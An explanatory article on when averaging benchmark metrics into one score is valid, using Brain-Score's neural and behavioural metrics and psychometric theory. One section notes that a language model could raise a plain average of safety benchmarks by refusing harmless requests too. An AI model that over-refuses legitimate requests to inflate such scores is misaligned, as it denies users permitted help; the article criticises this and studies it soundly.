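# Averaging different benchmark metrics into one score: when it is valid and how to check

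## What is a composite benchmark score, and how is it computed?

A composite benchmark score is a single number that summarises an AI model's results on several benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard test that anyone can run on any model, so that the results are comparable. Many leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by their results, include more than one benchmark. To rank the models, the organisers need one number for each, so they combine its results, usually by averaging them.

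Averaging benchmark scores is easy, but it is harder to tell whether the average means anything. For example, you can average a person's height in metres and weight in kilograms, but the result would not be a sensible way to rank people. Two benchmarks may rank the same models in quite different orders, or one may separate the models widely while another hardly separates them at all. You can't see either problem from the average alone.

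Brain-Score is a good case study because its components are very different and researchers have checked how well they fit together. This public platform ranks artificial neural networks by how closely they resemble the brains and behaviour of people and monkeys. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, according to MIT Quest for Intelligence, which now develops it with EPFL, the Swiss university where Schrimpf has his laboratory. The platform also covers language models, but its older and larger part covers vision.

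### The table behind the ranking

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, treat Brain-Score as a table with one row per model and one column per metric. They use "metric" for any function that gives each model one number. Brain-Score's developers use it only for the comparison formula, and call the formula plus a particular set of data a "benchmark". Neural metrics measure how well a model's internal activity predicts or resembles recorded brain activity, and behavioural metrics measure how closely its answers or errors match those of humans or monkeys.

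Anything that enters the final average, whether a single metric or the average of a group of them, is a component. If a model has the scores s₁, s₂, … sₖ on k components, its composite score is

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where the weights w add up to 1. These are the nominal weights, the ones the formula assigns on paper. In a plain average every one of them is 1/k.

The first version of Brain-Score (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) gave each network three scores, for predicting neural responses in V4, predicting neural responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), and matching human behaviour. V4 and IT are areas of the ventral stream, the pathway that lets primates recognise objects. Six of the paper's 25 networks appear here, but the standard deviations use the scores of all 25.

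| | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | .663 | .606 | .378 | .549 |
| ResNet-101 | .653 | .585 | .389 | .542 |
| PNASNet | .644 | .590 | .351 | .528 |
| VGG-19 | .672 | .566 | .338 | .525 |
| AlexNet | .631 | .589 | .245 | .488 |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | .641 | .542 | .180 | .454 |
| Standard deviation, 25 networks | .013 | .016 | .056 | .022 |
| Noise ceiling | .892 | .817 | .497 | |

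DenseNet-169's composite is (.663 + .606 + .378) / 3 = .549, the highest of the 25. It has the best score only on IT; VGG-19 has the best V4 score, and ResNet-101 has the best behavioural score.

The standard deviation measures how widely the models differ on a metric. It comes from squaring each model's distance from the average score, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The result is roughly how far a typical model's score is from the average. On V4 it is .013, so the networks score nearly the same, while on behaviour it is about four times as large.

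A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Near 1, high values in one list go with high values in the other. Near 0, the values in one list don't help predict those in the other, and below 0, high values in one go with low values in the other. The ordinary version, Pearson correlation, uses the numbers themselves. A rank correlation uses only each entry's place in the order, so it measures how similarly two metrics rank the same models.

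Brain-Score uses correlations within its metrics to compare a model with a brain across many images. Researchers also correlate one metric with another, comparing two columns of the table across many models. In the 2018 paper, behaviour scores correlated .66 with V4 scores and .86 with IT scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as grounds for keeping all three, since a column that merely repeated another would add nothing.

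### Predicting neurons

No unit in a model corresponds to a particular neuron in a monkey's brain, so units and neurons can't be compared directly. Neural predictivity, the main neural metric, uses a regression instead.

The recordings come from an experiment in which Majaj and colleagues showed two macaques 2,560 greyscale pictures of objects such as faces, cars and fruits on natural backgrounds. Each picture appeared about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time. Implanted electrodes recorded 88 neurons in V4 and 168 in IT. A neuron's response to a picture is its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appears.

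Schrimpf and colleagues then ran the same pictures through each network and read off its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce. For every neuron they fitted

y = Xw + ε

where y is the neuron's response to each picture, X the network's activations, w a set of regression weights (nothing to do with the weights in the composite) and ε the noise in the recording. In words, they looked for the mixture of the network's units that best reproduces the neuron. With thousands of units to mix, a good fit on the pictures used for fitting proves very little. They therefore fitted the weights on some of the pictures and predicted the responses to the others, the held-out images. The correlation between predicted and measured responses on the held-out images is that neuron's score.

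They then took the median over all the neurons in an area, and averaged the medians from several splits of the pictures. They did this for each network layer they had selected and kept the best layer for each brain area. On the current platform, the person who submits a model names the layer for each area, according to BERG's *brainscore_vision*, the documentation of a tool that simulates brain responses with Brain-Score models. The same page describes recordings from two earlier areas of the ventral stream, 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2, in monkeys looking at synthetic textures.

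A high score therefore means that some weighted combination of a layer's units tracks the neurons' responses to new pictures. It does not show that the network is wired like the brain or uses those units in the same way.

### Matching behaviour

The behavioural metric in the 2018 paper uses people's choices instead of electrode recordings. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 1,472 people saw pictures for a tenth of a second each and then chose between two objects, the right one and one of 23 wrong ones. For each of 240 pictures, the results show how often people chose correctly against each wrong object, such as how often they recognised a particular dog when the alternative was a bear or a zebra.

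To test a network on the same task, Schrimpf and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its last layer of features, using other pictures, to output a probability for each of the 24 objects. If the picture shows a dog and the alternative is a bear, the network's score for that trial is p(dog) / (p(dog) + p(bear)). They converted the human and network maps to d′, a measure from psychology that adjusts for a tendency to over-report some objects. Then they subtracted the average for each pair of objects, because otherwise a network could raise its score just by confusing dogs with bears more often than with zebras. The score is based on the correlation between the two resulting maps.

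This score measures how similar a network's mistakes are to people's, rather than how accurate the network is. A network that made no mistakes would not get a perfect score, because people do make mistakes. PNASNet was the most accurate of the networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 82.9% correct, yet its behavioural score is well below ResNet-101's. In about 4% of the comparisons PNASNet was clearly better than people, which lowered its score.

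Brain-Score has since added other behavioural metrics. Ahlert and colleagues describe error consistency, which measures whether humans and machines make errors on the same images, and shape bias, which measures whether a model relies on shape, as people do, when an object's shape and surface texture conflict.

### The noise ceiling

A monkey's neuron fires differently each time the monkey sees the same picture, so even a perfect model of the neuron could not predict its responses exactly. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score such a model could reach. Schrimpf and colleagues calculated it by splitting the repeated trials into two halves and correlating them. The ceilings were .892 for V4, .817 for IT and .497 for behaviour.

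A behavioural score of .378 seems poor beside .663 on V4, but it is measured against a much lower ceiling. How much lower is not quite clear, because the paper's formula for behaviour already divides by the square root of the data's reliability. A score corrected like that should have a ceiling of 1, which seems inconsistent with the paper's comparison of its behavioural scores with .497. The neural ceilings reflect only how consistent each neuron is with itself. A model of the average monkey could not match every quirk of two particular animals, so Schrimpf and colleagues call these ceilings an upper bound.

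In 2018 Brain-Score averaged the raw scores, but the platform now adjusts each score for its ceiling first. Brain-Score's *Benchmarks*, a page of the official documentation, defines a score of 1 as a match at ceiling level, so a model with .8 against a ceiling of .8 gets 1. In the sample output in the README file of Brain-Score's code, a model has a raw score of .225 on an IT benchmark with a ceiling of .816, and a final score of .076. Dividing the raw score by the ceiling gives .276, and squaring that gives .076, so the platform squares the ratio for at least this benchmark. The same calculation would turn DenseNet-169's .606 on IT into about .55. Squaring is a common step that turns a correlation into a share of explained variance, but it stretches the gaps near the top, so models at 90% and 80% of the ceiling score .81 and .64. Adjusting for ceilings gives every metric the same maximum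 but not the same spread.

### Why a plain mean?

Schrimpf and colleagues justified the mean of V4, IT and behaviour in a single sentence. They conceded that it does not adjust for the scales of the three scores and so "may be penalizing scores with low variance". In the table, a network one standard deviation better than average on behaviour gains about .019 on the composite, while a network one standard deviation better on V4 gains only about .004. VGG-19 has the best V4 score of all 25 networks but ranks 17th overall.

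They considered ranking the networks on each metric and combining the ranks instead, but rejected this because ranking assumes that differences between scores are significant. The objection is fair, since on V4 one place separates a score of .655 from a score of .653, which a fresh set of pictures could easily reverse, and one place also separates .628 from .613. The mean at least keeps small differences small, but this is only a reason to prefer averaging to ranking. Dividing each score by its metric's standard deviation would have addressed the worry about scale without using ranks, although the scores would then shift whenever new models were added to the table.

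Two years later, the same group gave a different kind of reason for weighting scores equally. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) wanted to reward models that do well on every benchmark, so they needed some aggregate, such as the mean or the worst score. Version 1.0 of the platform weighted all the scores equally because they thought it would be arbitrary, at that stage, to treat some benchmarks as more important than others. They hoped that researchers would go on to argue about which benchmarks matter most.

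Equal weighting still involves a choice about what to weight equally. In 2018 two of the three components were neural, so brain recordings had a combined nominal weight of two thirds and behaviour had one third. The 2020 paper suggested averaging the benchmarks within each brain area first, then giving the areas equal weight.

The platform moved towards a hierarchy of this sort. Ahlert and colleagues describe an overall score that is the mean of a neural score and a behavioural score, with the neural metrics grouped into V1, V2, V4 and IT. Engineering measures such as ImageNet accuracy form a separate group that does not count towards the total. The change raises behaviour's nominal weight from one third to one half. Its real influence is larger, since Ahlert and colleagues found that it accounts for nearly all the variation in the average. If the four areas count equally within the neural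 half, each has a weight of one eighth, and a metric that shares its area with nine others has a weight of one eightieth. A metric's weight therefore falls each time someone adds another to its area.

Brain-Score's home page, *Integrative Benchmarks*, describes the score more loosely, as a model's average across all the benchmarks, which the leaderboard uses to rank models. Taken literally, that would be one flat average, in which whichever side has more benchmarks, neural or behavioural, counts for more. The page mentions "dozens" of neural and behavioural measurements and gives no count of models. Schrimpf (2025), in slides for a seminar at EPFL, put the benchmarks at more than 100. Quanta Magazine's *How AI models are helping to understand and control the brain* (2025) reports that researchers have tested thousands of models on the platform since 2017.

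The leaderboard has changed from a static ranking into an interactive tool for examining particular kinds of alignment, according to MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President* (2025). Researchers still use the overall score, and not only for ranking. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) correlates a measure of how well each of 12 networks captures texture perception with the network's Brain-Score results for the four brain areas, its neural and behavioural scores, and its overall average. In a study like this, any effect of averaging on the scores carries over into the correlation.

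## When is an average a fair summary of several metrics?

Two groups of researchers interpret low correlations between Brain-Score's metrics in ways that are hard to reconcile. Schrimpf and colleagues kept V4, IT and behaviour as separate components because the three did not correlate perfectly, so they treat a low correlation as a reason to add a metric to the average. Ahlert and colleagues, writing about the average of the four brain areas, expect averaging to work well "if those scores are highly correlated and similarly distributed", which makes a low correlation a reason to distrust the average.

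Most psychological tests also turn many answers into one score. Psychometrics, the theory of such tests, has two justifications for adding scores together, and only one requires the scores to correlate.

### Several readings of one trait

Suppose you weigh a parcel on five cheap kitchen scales. The readings differ, but all of them depend on the parcel's weight, so their average is usually a better estimate than any single reading. Psychologists speak of reflective measurement when the thing behind the readings is a trait that nobody can observe directly. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, writes it as

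xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ

where xᵢ is a person's score on measure i, ξ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the trait affects that measure, and δᵢ is whatever is peculiar to the measure, including random error. One of his examples is the freedom that people feel they have at work. Employees rate statements such as "Making my own decisions". Someone who feels more freedom should agree more with every statement, so the answers have to correlate, and dropping one statement leaves the meaning of the total unchanged.

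Averaging helps here because the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and equally large, the average of k measures has 1/k the error variance of a single measure, while the variance from the trait they share stays the same. When the measures have equal spread and all correlate r with one another, the trait accounts for kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) of the average's variance. With r = .5, that share is .67 for two measures and .83 for five. With r = .2, it is .56 for five measures, so 44% of the average's variance is still error.

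Independent errors are a strong assumption for AI benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, examines whether two benchmarks rank models similarly because they target the same concept or because they share a format. SGBench-mcq, which uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models refuse requests, ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-form answers. Averaging can't remove an error that all the components share. The two neural scores of 2018 have this weakness because they come from the same two monkeys, the same pictures and the same kind of regression.

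### Parts of a defined whole

The other justification is formative measurement, in which the components are different things that together make up a whole. Edwards gives the example of overall job satisfaction, which combines satisfaction with the work, the pay, the co-workers, the supervisor and the chances of promotion. People can love their work and resent their pay, so the parts need not correlate, but leaving out pay changes what "job satisfaction" means. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, a paper on how psychiatrists define addiction, describes the formative approach as "measurement by fiat" because an authority decides which criteria count.

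Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, split this category into causal and composite indicators. Causal indicators affect something that exists apart from them. For example, changing jobs, divorcing and moving house all cause stress, but stress has other causes too, so an equation for it needs an error term for the causes not listed. Composite indicators are just the terms of an exact weighted sum. They need not share a concept, and their coefficients are applied weights rather than estimated effects.

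A leaderboard average is a composite in this sense. The organisers chose to weight each of the k components by 1/k, and nobody has estimated how much a good V4 score contributes to being brain-like. No data could therefore show that the weights are wrong, but people can still argue about them, because they set how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. In a plain mean, a gain of .01 on one component offsets a loss of .01 on any other. Among the 25 networks of 2018, V4 scores ranged from .613 to .672 and behavioural scores from .180 to .389. Going from the worst V4 score to the best therefore offset a loss of .059 in the behavioural score, a bit more than a quarter of the behavioural range. A neuroscientist might find that trade-off acceptable or absurd, and the paper gives no argument for it.

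Edwards doesn't think formative measurement works at all. He compares it to a survey question that asks for one rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness together. A trained survey designer would split that question into three. Edwards argues that adding up the three answers afterwards brings back the ambiguity that the split removed. He also objects that formative models treat their components as free of error, which is untrue of recordings from neurons.

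Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) answered this criticism in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, which they called a minority report. But they defend causal indicators, which affect something that exists apart from them, so their argument does little to support a leaderboard score. Edwards's objection seems to me too strong for a ranking whose organisers openly say what they value, but it does count against the claim that the resulting number measures a property of the model.

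In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 61.2% defined the thing they tested as a composite, while 36.5% treated it as a single whole. "Agentic capabilities", for example, can include recognising what a user wants and producing structured output. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately, but accept combined scores where no single measure is adequate.

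### High scores make up for low ones

An average lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another, a property called compensation. Scores of .50 and .30, .40 and .40, and .80 and zero all have a mean of .40. Compensation does little harm when the metrics are repeated measurements of one trait, since a single low score is then mostly bad luck, but it can hide a failure when they measure distinct parts. Ahlert and colleagues wonder whether a high IT score should count for less when the model does poorly on V1 and V2, since the model may be reaching the right result by the wrong route. A plain mean doesn't make this adjustment.

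In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 language models. Five of the benchmarks reward models for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards them for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated .89 with each other and between −.67 and −.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. A model can therefore raise its plain average by refusing more requests of every kind, because its gains on several benchmarks can outweigh its loss on OR-Bench-Hard.

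Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging them with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The mean correlation among the three benchmarks rose from −.18 to .78. The rank correlation between models' results on 25 well-chosen questions and on the full composite rose from .79 to .96. The reversed version is clearly a better measure of one trait, which they call refusal strictness, but it also gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, which is undesirable in a safe assistant. The original average has worse statistics but rewards the right behaviour. Statistics alone can't settle which version to use, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that any combined score "encodes a substantive choice" about how to value the outcomes.

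### Rescaling one metric can change the order

Take two models and two metrics, where the second metric has a noise ceiling of .5:

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Mean | Metric 2 ÷ .5 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .50 | .30 | .40 | .60 | .55 |
| Model B | .40 | .38 | .39 | .76 | .58 |

Model A leads on the raw scores, but Model B leads after the division. Dividing a metric by .5 doubles every difference on it, so it affects the ranking the same way as doubling the metric's weight. A is ahead by .10 on the first metric and behind by .08 on the second, so B takes the lead when the second metric counts for more than 1.25 times as much as the first, which happens when the second metric is divided by any ceiling below .8.

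The order of two networks in the 2018 Brain-Score table also depends on how the scores are corrected for noise. NASNet-Large scored .650 on V4, .591 on IT and .339 on behaviour, and Inception-v4 scored .628, .575 and .371. The raw means are .527 and .525, which puts NASNet-Large ahead. Dividing each score by its noise ceiling before averaging gives .711 and .718, which puts Inception-v4 ahead. This reversal depends on dividing the behaviour score by its ceiling. The formula for behaviour appears to have corrected for noise already, and if so, only the two neural scores need dividing and NASNet-Large leads again. The gaps are tiny, so the order of these two networks matters little in itself.

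Some changes of scale don't affect the ranking. You can add the same number to every model's score on one metric, provided that every model has a score on it, because every mean then rises by the same amount. You can also multiply all the metrics by one positive number, or apply any increasing function to the finished average, such as turning it into a percentage. The ranking therefore depends on the metrics' units but not on their zero points. Multiplying a single metric by its own factor changes its weight in the ranking unless you adjust its nominal weight to compensate.

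No choice of weights can undo a curved transformation, such as squaring each score before averaging. Squaring also favours models with uneven scores. A model that scores .50 and .30 has a lower mean (.40) than one that scores .41 on both metrics, but after squaring, its mean is higher (.170 against .168).

### Weak correlation gives the weights more power

Models A and B could change places only because each was better on one metric. If A had been better on both, no set of positive weights could have put B ahead. In *Rank robustness of composite indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) used this idea to test the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by combining several measures of development. They found that some comparisons between countries hold under any change of weights, while others are quite sensitive to the weights. In a later paper, *Composite Indices* (2013), they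 linked the number of comparisons that hold to Kendall's tau, a rank correlation.

For two metrics with no ties, Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that the metrics put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. At a tau of .8, the metrics agree on the order of 90% of pairs, and no choice of positive weights can reverse those. That share falls to 60% at a tau of .2 and 50% at zero. Adding more metrics can lower it further. With four unrelated metrics, only one pair in eight has the same order on all four, and the order of the other seven depends on the weights.

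The choice of weights matters more when the metrics are less correlated. If two standardised metrics correlate .9, a composite that weights them equally correlates .99 with one that weights them 80% to 20%, so the choice hardly matters. If the metrics correlate .2, the composites correlate .90, which is low enough to change the ranks of many models when scores are close. If the metrics correlate −.5, the composites correlate only .69.

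*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a critical review of wellbeing indices, recommends using the simplest method when the indicators mostly correlate positively and the rankings are stable, and otherwise asking whether a single number is justified. The review compares the plain mean with 16 other ways of combining five indicators for ten invented countries. Thirteen of these methods gave rankings that correlated between .88 and .99 with those from the plain mean, and most of the changes affected countries with uneven scores across the indicators. Two methods that derive the weights from the data correlated at only .55 and .56. The review's advice follows from the arithmetic, even though ten invented countries can't show how large such effects are in practice.

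### What a low correlation justifies

Schrimpf and colleagues were right to avoid duplicate components, but their test is much too easy to pass. Behaviour and IT correlated .86 across models, but two readings of the same trait would also correlate .86 if 14% of the variance in each were noise. A column of random numbers would pass even more easily, since it correlates with nothing. Edwards warns of the same mistake in management research, where people conclude that poorly correlated measures must be formative when they may just be bad.

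Kruasom (2026) argues in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that researchers reason in the wrong order when they start from the statistics and work back to what the concept must be. A strong correlation between metrics doesn't prove that they measure a common trait, because a shared method can also produce one. To justify including a component, you need a reason to think that it belongs to the whole. Schrimpf and colleagues had one for V4 and IT, since both brain areas lie on the pathway that recognises objects. Ahlert and colleagues say that low correlations suggest that alignment has several dimensions only if the metrics are sound.

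A sound and distinct metric is worth reporting in the table, but its correlation with the other metrics does not determine whether it belongs in an average or how much weight it should get.

Ahlert and colleagues give a sufficient condition for an average to be a fair summary: its components correlate highly and have similar distributions. The average then ranks models much as each component would, whatever the weights. High correlation matters more than similar distributions. Suppose one of two metrics has a quarter of the other's spread. If they correlate at .9, their plain mean still correlates at .94 with the narrower one, but if they correlate at .2, that falls to .42. Even when the condition holds, the average may not measure brain-likeness, because all the components could share the same flaw.

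An average can be a fair summary even when the metrics are not correlated. Suppose a firm gives an AI model 600 documents to summarise and 400 coding tasks. Model X succeeds on 90% of the summaries and 50% of the coding tasks, so it completes 740 of the 1,000. Model Y succeeds on 85% and 70%, so it completes 790. Averaging the success rates with weights of .6 and .4 gives exactly these shares, .74 and .79, and would do so even if summarising and coding scores had a correlation of −1 across all models. The distributions of the scores don't have to match either. If models differ more on coding, coding will largely decide the ranking, and it should, because it accounts for most of the difference in how much work they get done.

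This average is fair because both scores are in the same unit, tasks completed, and the weights come from the firm's actual workload. Ahlert and colleagues make a point close to the first condition elsewhere in their paper, where they say that neural and behavioural scores should ideally share a common metric space. Brain-Score meets neither condition. How well a model predicts a neuron's firing and how closely its mistakes match people's are not measured in a common unit, and there is no workload from which to set their weights.

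Builders of country indices often look for moderate correlations between indicators. Under the methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), indicators should correlate mostly positively but not strongly, with a suggested minimum of .30, and two indicators are redundant at .92. The Brain-Score correlations of .66 and .86 both fall within that range. These cut-offs are rules of thumb and don't determine what the weights should be. The index's team found that one indicator was somewhat redundant and could have had a lower weight, but kept equal weights because they are simpler and easier to communicate.

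Brain-Score's developers could still argue that one trait lies behind all their metrics, but that would explain agreement only at the top of the ranking. A network with the brain's own mechanisms would reach the ceiling on every metric, so every metric would rank it first. This gives no reason to expect the metrics to agree about two networks far from the ceiling, one closer on V4 and the other closer on behaviour. All 25 networks in the 2018 table were well short of the ceilings.

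## How can you test whether the metrics rank models alike?

You can test this by correlating each pair of metrics across the same models, then checking how much the result depends on which models you chose. Most mistakes come from the choice of models, and one such mistake affects the correlations of .66 and .86 that Schrimpf and colleagues published in 2018.

### Choosing the models

You can only correlate two metrics across models that have a score on both. If you calculate each correlation using whichever models the two metrics share, the correlations cover different sets of models, and you can't tell whether they differ because of the metrics or because of the models. The simplest rule is to keep only the models with a score on every metric.

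Using only models that have a score on every metric can exclude many of them. Ahlert and colleagues started with the 241 models then on Brain-Score, found 95 with all the scores, and had 88 left after removing duplicates and one network that got less than 1.9% of ImageNet right. Tables for language models have even more gaps. One of the tables in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks, but only 33.8% of its cells contain a score, so the rule could easily leave no models. In that case you can drop the metrics with the most gaps, or use a method such as expectation maximisation, which estimates the correlations from an incomplete table but relies on assumptions about the missing scores.

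The test also requires checking whether missing scores are stored as zeros. Ahlert and colleagues treated scores of exactly zero on Brain-Score as missing evaluations. If they were counted as real scores, models would appear to fail on many metrics at once, creating a spurious correlation between those metrics. Models with scores on every metric may also not be typical. Ahlert and colleagues suspect that some authors never had their models rescored when the platform added new metrics, in which case keeping only complete models favours those whose authors had them rescored.

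### One pair by hand

Spearman's rank correlation is the usual choice for comparing rankings. These are five of the networks from the 2018 paper, with their scores for predicting IT neurons and for matching human behaviour:

| | IT | Behaviour | IT rank | Behaviour rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | .606 | .378 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| ResNet-101 | .585 | .389 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
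| PNASNet | .590 | .351 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| VGG-19 | .566 | .338 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | .542 | .180 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With n models and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = .70. If two models tie, each gets the average of the ranks they would otherwise have taken, and the statistics package SAS then applies the ordinary Pearson formula to the ranks. Without ties, the Pearson formula gives the same result as the formula above.

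Kendall's tau instead compares the models in pairs. Five networks make ten pairs, and the two metrics order eight of them the same way. They disagree about DenseNet-169 against ResNet-101 and about ResNet-101 against PNASNet, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = .60. When there are ties, the version in *G02BNF*, a routine in the NAG numerical software library, uses a smaller denominator.

The Pearson correlation of the raw scores is .88, much higher than either rank correlation, because SqueezeNet scores far below the other models on behaviour. Without SqueezeNet, the Pearson correlation falls to .62 and the Spearman correlation to .40.

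Ahlert and colleagues chose Spearman because they wanted to compare rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) makes a similar case for ranks, since a model with an extreme score affects Pearson more than other models do. But a plain average adds up the raw scores, so how closely it follows each component depends on the Pearson correlations and the metrics' spreads. Both correlations are therefore worth computing. If Pearson is much higher than Spearman, plotting the two metrics against each other can show whether a few models lie far from the rest.

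Pearson and Kendall correlations aren't interchangeable. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared over 40 language-model benchmarks and found Pearson values about .2 higher than Kendall's. The paper's fitted line, Pearson = .86 × Kendall + .21, gives a smaller gap where agreement is high, about .14 at a Kendall's tau of .5 and .10 at .8. A correlation of .7 therefore means stronger agreement if it is Kendall's than if it is Pearson's.

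### Reading the matrix

With k metrics there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 3 for the Brain-Score of 2018 and 1,275 for the 51 metrics of 2024. People usually show the values for these pairs in a square matrix, with the metrics in the same order along both sides. Placing related metrics next to each other makes groups that agree show up as blocks of high values along the diagonal. A high average can hide a metric that disagrees with all the others, so the lowest values are worth checking too, especially negative ones.

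Perlitz and colleagues advise against judging a benchmark by its correlation with just one other benchmark, because the result depends heavily on which one you pick. They compare it with an aggregate of several benchmarks instead. This works if you already trust the aggregate, but it is circular if the aggregate is what you are testing. In that case, you can still correlate each metric with the average of the others to find any that rank models differently.

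### Correcting for many comparisons

Even unrelated metrics will show some correlation in a small sample. A permutation test shuffles one column many times and counts how often the correlation is at least as high as the real one, which shows how easily chance could produce it. With five models, you can check all 120 possible orders. Of these, 14 give a Spearman correlation of .70 or more, so the p-value is 14/120, or .12, and the correlation in the example above could easily be luck. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models predict the effects of changes at companies, used 10,000 shuffles to check whether its ranking of 12 models matched their ranking on real changes. The correlation was .92, with a p-value of .0002.

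A correlation matrix involves many significance tests, one for each pair of metrics. At the usual threshold of .05, about 64 of 1,275 unrelated pairs would look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of pairs. Ahlert and colleagues used it in a comparison of 42 models, which lowered the threshold to .0009. A pair of metrics then needed a correlation of about .49 to count as significant, against about .30 without the correction. With 88 models, a correlation of .35 would meet the same threshold.

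As Ahlert and colleagues note, the correction is very conservative. It reduces false positives but misses more real correlations, so a correlation that fails the test could still be real. Passing doesn't establish much either, because the test only checks whether the correlation differs from zero. Two metrics that correlate at .35 can pass and still rank many models differently. A confidence interval is more useful here. For a Pearson correlation of .54 over 25 independent models, the 95% interval runs from roughly .19 to .77, which covers weak to fairly strong agreement.

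### The range of models

The correlation between two metrics depends on how much the models differ. If you give two exams to a class of physics students and a class of eight-year-olds, the scores will correlate strongly because the eight-year-olds fail both exams, even if the exams rank the physics students completely differently.

Schrimpf and colleagues did something similar in 2018. Their published correlations cover all the models they tested. Besides well-known networks, these included the BaseNets, a family of small networks that they had built themselves and captured at various stages of training. They don't say how many networks went into the two correlations, but the p-values they give for related correlations imply about 200. The paper's main table lists 25, including only the best BaseNet, and the Pearson correlations over those are much lower:

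| Networks | V4 and behaviour | IT and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All networks, as published | .66 | .86 |
| The 25 in the main table | .05 | .54 |
| Without the two SqueezeNets (23) | .01 | .01 |
| Also without AlexNet and the BaseNet (21) | −.31 | .20 |

The last row leaves out the four networks with the lowest composite scores, which also have the four lowest behaviour scores. Among the remaining 21, networks that predict V4 better tend to match human behaviour slightly worse.

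The .54 correlation for IT depends entirely on two versions of SqueezeNet, which rank last on both metrics. Spearman's coefficient is less sensitive to them, but it also falls, from .30 over 25 networks to .16 over 21. So the published .86 is mostly evidence that half-trained networks score badly on both metrics, and little evidence about whether IT and behaviour rank good networks alike. Schrimpf and colleagues found the same pattern with a different pair of measures. Brain-Score correlated .92 with ImageNet accuracy among networks below 70% accuracy, but not significantly among those above 70%.

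A formula can predict how much a wider range should raise a correlation. RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection*, a help page for a statistics package, gives it as

R = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

where r is the correlation in the narrow group, and U is the spread in the wide group divided by the spread in the narrow one. Adding the four weakest networks makes the spread of behaviour scores about 3.1 times as large, so an r of .20 should become .53. The actual figure is .54. That looks like a triumph for the formula, but it's partly luck. Starting from the 23 networks without the SqueezeNets, the formula predicts about .01 for all 25. It assumes that the same straight-line relationship holds across the whole range, and four networks can't show whether it does.

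The relevant row of the table depends on which models you want to compare. The wide range shows whether the metrics separate a trained network from a half-trained one. The narrow range is more relevant for choosing between good models, which is what people mostly use a leaderboard for. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agree less about neighbouring models in a ranking than about the same number of models picked at random. They recommend reporting the agreement at several scales, such as groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. They also recommend at least ten models in any comparison, because the correlation between two benchmarks can vary with a standard deviation of nearly .25 when there are only a few.

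Correlating the components within only the top half of a leaderboard can make them seem less related than they are, because the leaderboard ranks models by the average of those same components. With two components, a model that scores low on one can only make the cut by scoring high on the other, so the selection itself creates a negative relationship. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated this with two tests for job applicants that correlated .50. Keeping the top half on one test reduced the correlation to .33, and keeping the top half on the sum of both reduced it to .05. When the tests were uncorrelated, the same selection on the sum produced a correlation of −.47.

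One real example comes from admission to medical and dental schools in Belgium, where about 30% of applicants passed a battery of tests. Among those admitted, science knowledge and cognitive ability correlated only .13, but correcting for the selection raised the correlation to .46. A leaderboard that publishes only its top 20 models has the same problem, so its metrics will seem to disagree more than they do across all models. If you need a narrow range, you can choose the models by something outside the average, such as ImageNet accuracy or release date.

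### Noise in each metric

Random error in the scores pulls correlations towards zero. If two metrics would correlate r without any error, the correlation you can expect to observe is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

A metric's reliability is the correlation between its scores from two independent runs on the same models. If two metrics measure exactly the same thing but have reliabilities of .75 and .90, their scores would correlate at only .82.

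The 2018 behavioural metric already uses this formula to correct for noise when comparing one model with people across images. But correlating two metrics requires knowing how reliably each one separates models, which this correction doesn't measure. A noisy neuron can lower every model's score by the same proportion without changing their order.

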